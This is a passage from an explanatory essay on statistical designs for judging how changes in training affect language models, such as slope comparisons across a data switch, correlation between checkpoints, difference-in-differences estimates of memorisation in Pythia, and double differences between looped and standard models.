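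Varying the share requires several training runs, so it can't be used with a model that nobody can fine-tune. It suits a developer who can afford a handful of fine-tunes from an expensive base model but not several at each share. With one run per share, the scatter around the fitted line replaces the spread among reruns as the measure of noise, which assumes that the true relationship has the shape of that line. Spreading the runs across intermediate shares also reduces precision. Suppose the effect is proportional to the share and each run has a standard deviation of σ. Eight runs spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent estimate the full effect with a standard error of 1.08σ, while four runs at each end give 0.71σ. The intermediate shares are worth this loss mainly when the shape of the relationship matters, for example if the behaviour might appear only above some threshold.

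### Comparing slopes

Other ecological methods look for a change in trend. Wauchope, Amano and colleagues, in *Evaluating Impact Using Time-Series Data*, give the example of an elephant population that is shrinking until a hunting ban and growing afterwards. If the decline was long and the recovery has only begun, the average count is lower after the ban than before it, so a comparison of averages would suggest that the ban did harm. They recommend fitting a line to each period:

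value = a + b × time + c × after + d × (time × after)

where "after" is 0 before the intervention and 1 from then on, and time is counted from the intervention. The coefficient c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope. With a control site, the analysis compares c and d between the two sites.

Wauchope and colleagues applied this to counts of common mergansers, a kind of duck, at a site that became a protected area in 1997 and at a similar unprotected site. A comparison of averages found no significant effect (P = 0.38). The slope improved significantly more at the protected site (P = 0.01), with no sign of an immediate jump (P = 0.97). They treat the assumption of parallel trends as satisfied because the slopes before protection did not differ significantly (P = 0.09), but the data are also compatible with slopes that were already diverging.

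A developer could use the same analysis when a long training run switches to a new mixture of data partway through. Checkpoints from before the switch would show how a score was changing, and later ones would show whether the slope changed. This assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, which is doubtful because learning curves bend. Suppose a score rises by 10 points each time the number of steps doubles. It gains 10 points between steps 1,000 and 2,000 but only 5.8 between steps 2,000 and 3,000. A developer who had switched the data at step 2,000 and fitted straight lines would conclude that the new data had slowed learning, even if the new data had no effect. Plotting the score against the logarithm of the number of steps would avoid this error in the example. But a real curve may not follow a simple formula, and developers often change the learning rate at the same time as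 the data.

The checkpoints also provide less information than the same number of independent ones would. Each inherits the weights of the one before, so a run that is above its trend by chance at one checkpoint is likely to be above it at the next. If the correlation between neighbouring deviations is ρ, and it shrinks by a factor of ρ with each further checkpoint, the average of n checkpoints is only about as precise as the average of n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.8, averaging 20 checkpoints gives about the same precision as averaging two independent ones. An ordinary regression treats all 20 as independent, so its margins of error are far too narrow.

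Correcting for the correlation gives a fair description of this run, but it can't show how another run would have gone. Training a short branch is often a better use of computing time. The developer returns to the last checkpoint before the switch to new data and continues on the old data for a few thousand steps. This takes a fraction of the compute of a full rerun and provides a control for the bend in the curve and for the learning rate.

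### Difference-in-differences within one run

For one kind of question, a single training run contains its own controls. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, asked how much better a model predicts a text because it trained on that text. The texts in one batch are the treated units, texts held out of training are the controls, and saved checkpoints are the periods. If Ȳ_c(g) is the average log-probability that checkpoint c assigns to the texts in batch g, their estimate is

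memorisation = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_(g−1)(g)] − [Ȳ_c(held-out) − Ȳ_(g−1)(held-out)]

where g − 1 is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the batch. This is the BACI contrast, which economists call difference-in-differences.

Suppose that training on a batch raises its average log-probability from −4,000 to −3,940, while the average for the held-out texts rises from −3,950 to −3,920. The estimated memorisation is 60 − 30 = 30. Because the held-out texts were easier to predict from the start, comparing only the later values would give −20, as if training on the batch had made the model worse at predicting it.

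The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is parallel trends, which means that without training on the batch, the model's predictions of the batch's texts would have improved as much on average as its predictions of the held-out texts. The second is that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. Parallel trends is easier to defend here than in ecology, because the developers shuffled the training data and the model therefore saw the texts in random order. The assumption can still fail if the held-out texts come from a different mixture of sources and improve at a different rate. Near copies are also a risk, because the model has effectively trained on a held-out text if a near copy of it is in the training data. Lesci and colleagues reduced this risk by using models whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

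The study used Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Checkpoints were available every 1,000 steps, so the study treated each block of 1,000 batches as one group. In total, it followed 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts across 96 checkpoints.

All the groups showed some memorisation immediately after the models trained on them, but much of it had faded by the end of the first pass through the data. The remaining memorisation levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and it did not last in the smallest model. At the end of the first pass, memorisation was strongest for the texts used most recently in training. Lesci and colleagues suggest that developers put texts early in training if they don't want a model to memorise them.

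That advice is plausible, but the runs do not fully support it. The learning rate fell over most of training, so updates were larger for early texts than for late ones. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the learning rate explains why late texts persist. If so, placing a text early might offer less protection under a different schedule. Separating the effects of position and learning rate would require runs with other schedules.

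The method measures the effect of particular texts on one run. Lesci and colleagues distinguish this from "architectural" memorisation, an average over many runs with different seeds and data orders, which researchers estimate by retraining. The 14,300 texts make the estimates more precise for each Pythia model, but there is only one run of each size. The effect in one model is what matters in a dispute over whether that released model memorised a copyrighted book, but a claim about what the training recipe usually does would need more runs.

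The method also cannot measure how an intervention changes a model in general, because the treated and held-out texts go through the same model. Suppose the company with the customer-service dialogues withholds a random tenth of its warm ones from training. If training makes warm replies equally more probable on the withheld dialogues and on the rest, the difference-in-differences is zero, even though the model has thoroughly learned the tone. The subtraction removes effects that spread beyond the training examples, such as emergent misalignment, and these are usually the effects that researchers studying fine-tuning want to find.

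### Models with different starting points

Models from two companies already differ before fine-tuning, so an outsider comparing their fine-tuned versions needs the double difference. An experiment on model design illustrates this.

*Loop Before You Leap* (Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) studies why small language models often get worse at grammar when they train on captioned images as well as text. It tests whether grammar declines less in a looped model, which passes its input through the same 12 layers four times, than in a standard model. The table shows accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test, averaged over three seeds.

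| Model | Text only | With images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 12 layers | 75.21 | 71.37 | −3.84 |
| Looped, 12 layers used four times | 76.16 | 72.31 | −3.86 |
| Standard, 48 layers | 70.80 | 68.64 | −2.16 |

The looped model scored 0.94 points higher than the 12-layer standard model when both were trained with images, and it had almost the same lead when both were trained on text only. The difference between the two models' drops in score from text-only training to training with images is −0.01 points before rounding (95 per cent confidence interval −1.44 to 1.41), so there is no evidence that looping particularly helps a model to cope with images. The interval is too wide to rule out such a benefit, since at its upper end looping would have prevented more than a third of the drop.

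Captions also replaced half of the original text, so each drop combines the effects of new images and new language data. The double difference removes the effect of the language data only if both designs respond to it equally. Hotta and colleagues trained a control version of the looped model on the same captions without the images. The control scored 5.71 points below the text-only model, and adding the images recovered 1.85 points (interval −1.67 to 5.37). The language data and the way it was batched therefore probably caused most of the drop. Hotta and colleagues had no equivalent control for the standard model, so they could not test whether the two designs responded equally to the language data.

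A large initial gap makes even the double difference hard to interpret. Hotta and colleagues preregistered a comparison of the looped model with the 48-layer standard model, which takes the same computation to run. Adding images lowered the looped model's score by 1.69 points more than the 48-layer model's (90 per cent interval 0.16 to 3.22). This met their criterion for a reversed effect, although the 95 per cent interval included zero. But the 48-layer model started more than 5 points lower, and a model with weaker grammar may have less to lose. The contrast kept its sign on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range, so the choice of scale alone probably does not explain it. Hotta and colleagues could not tell whether looping or the higher starting score made the looped model more vulnerable.
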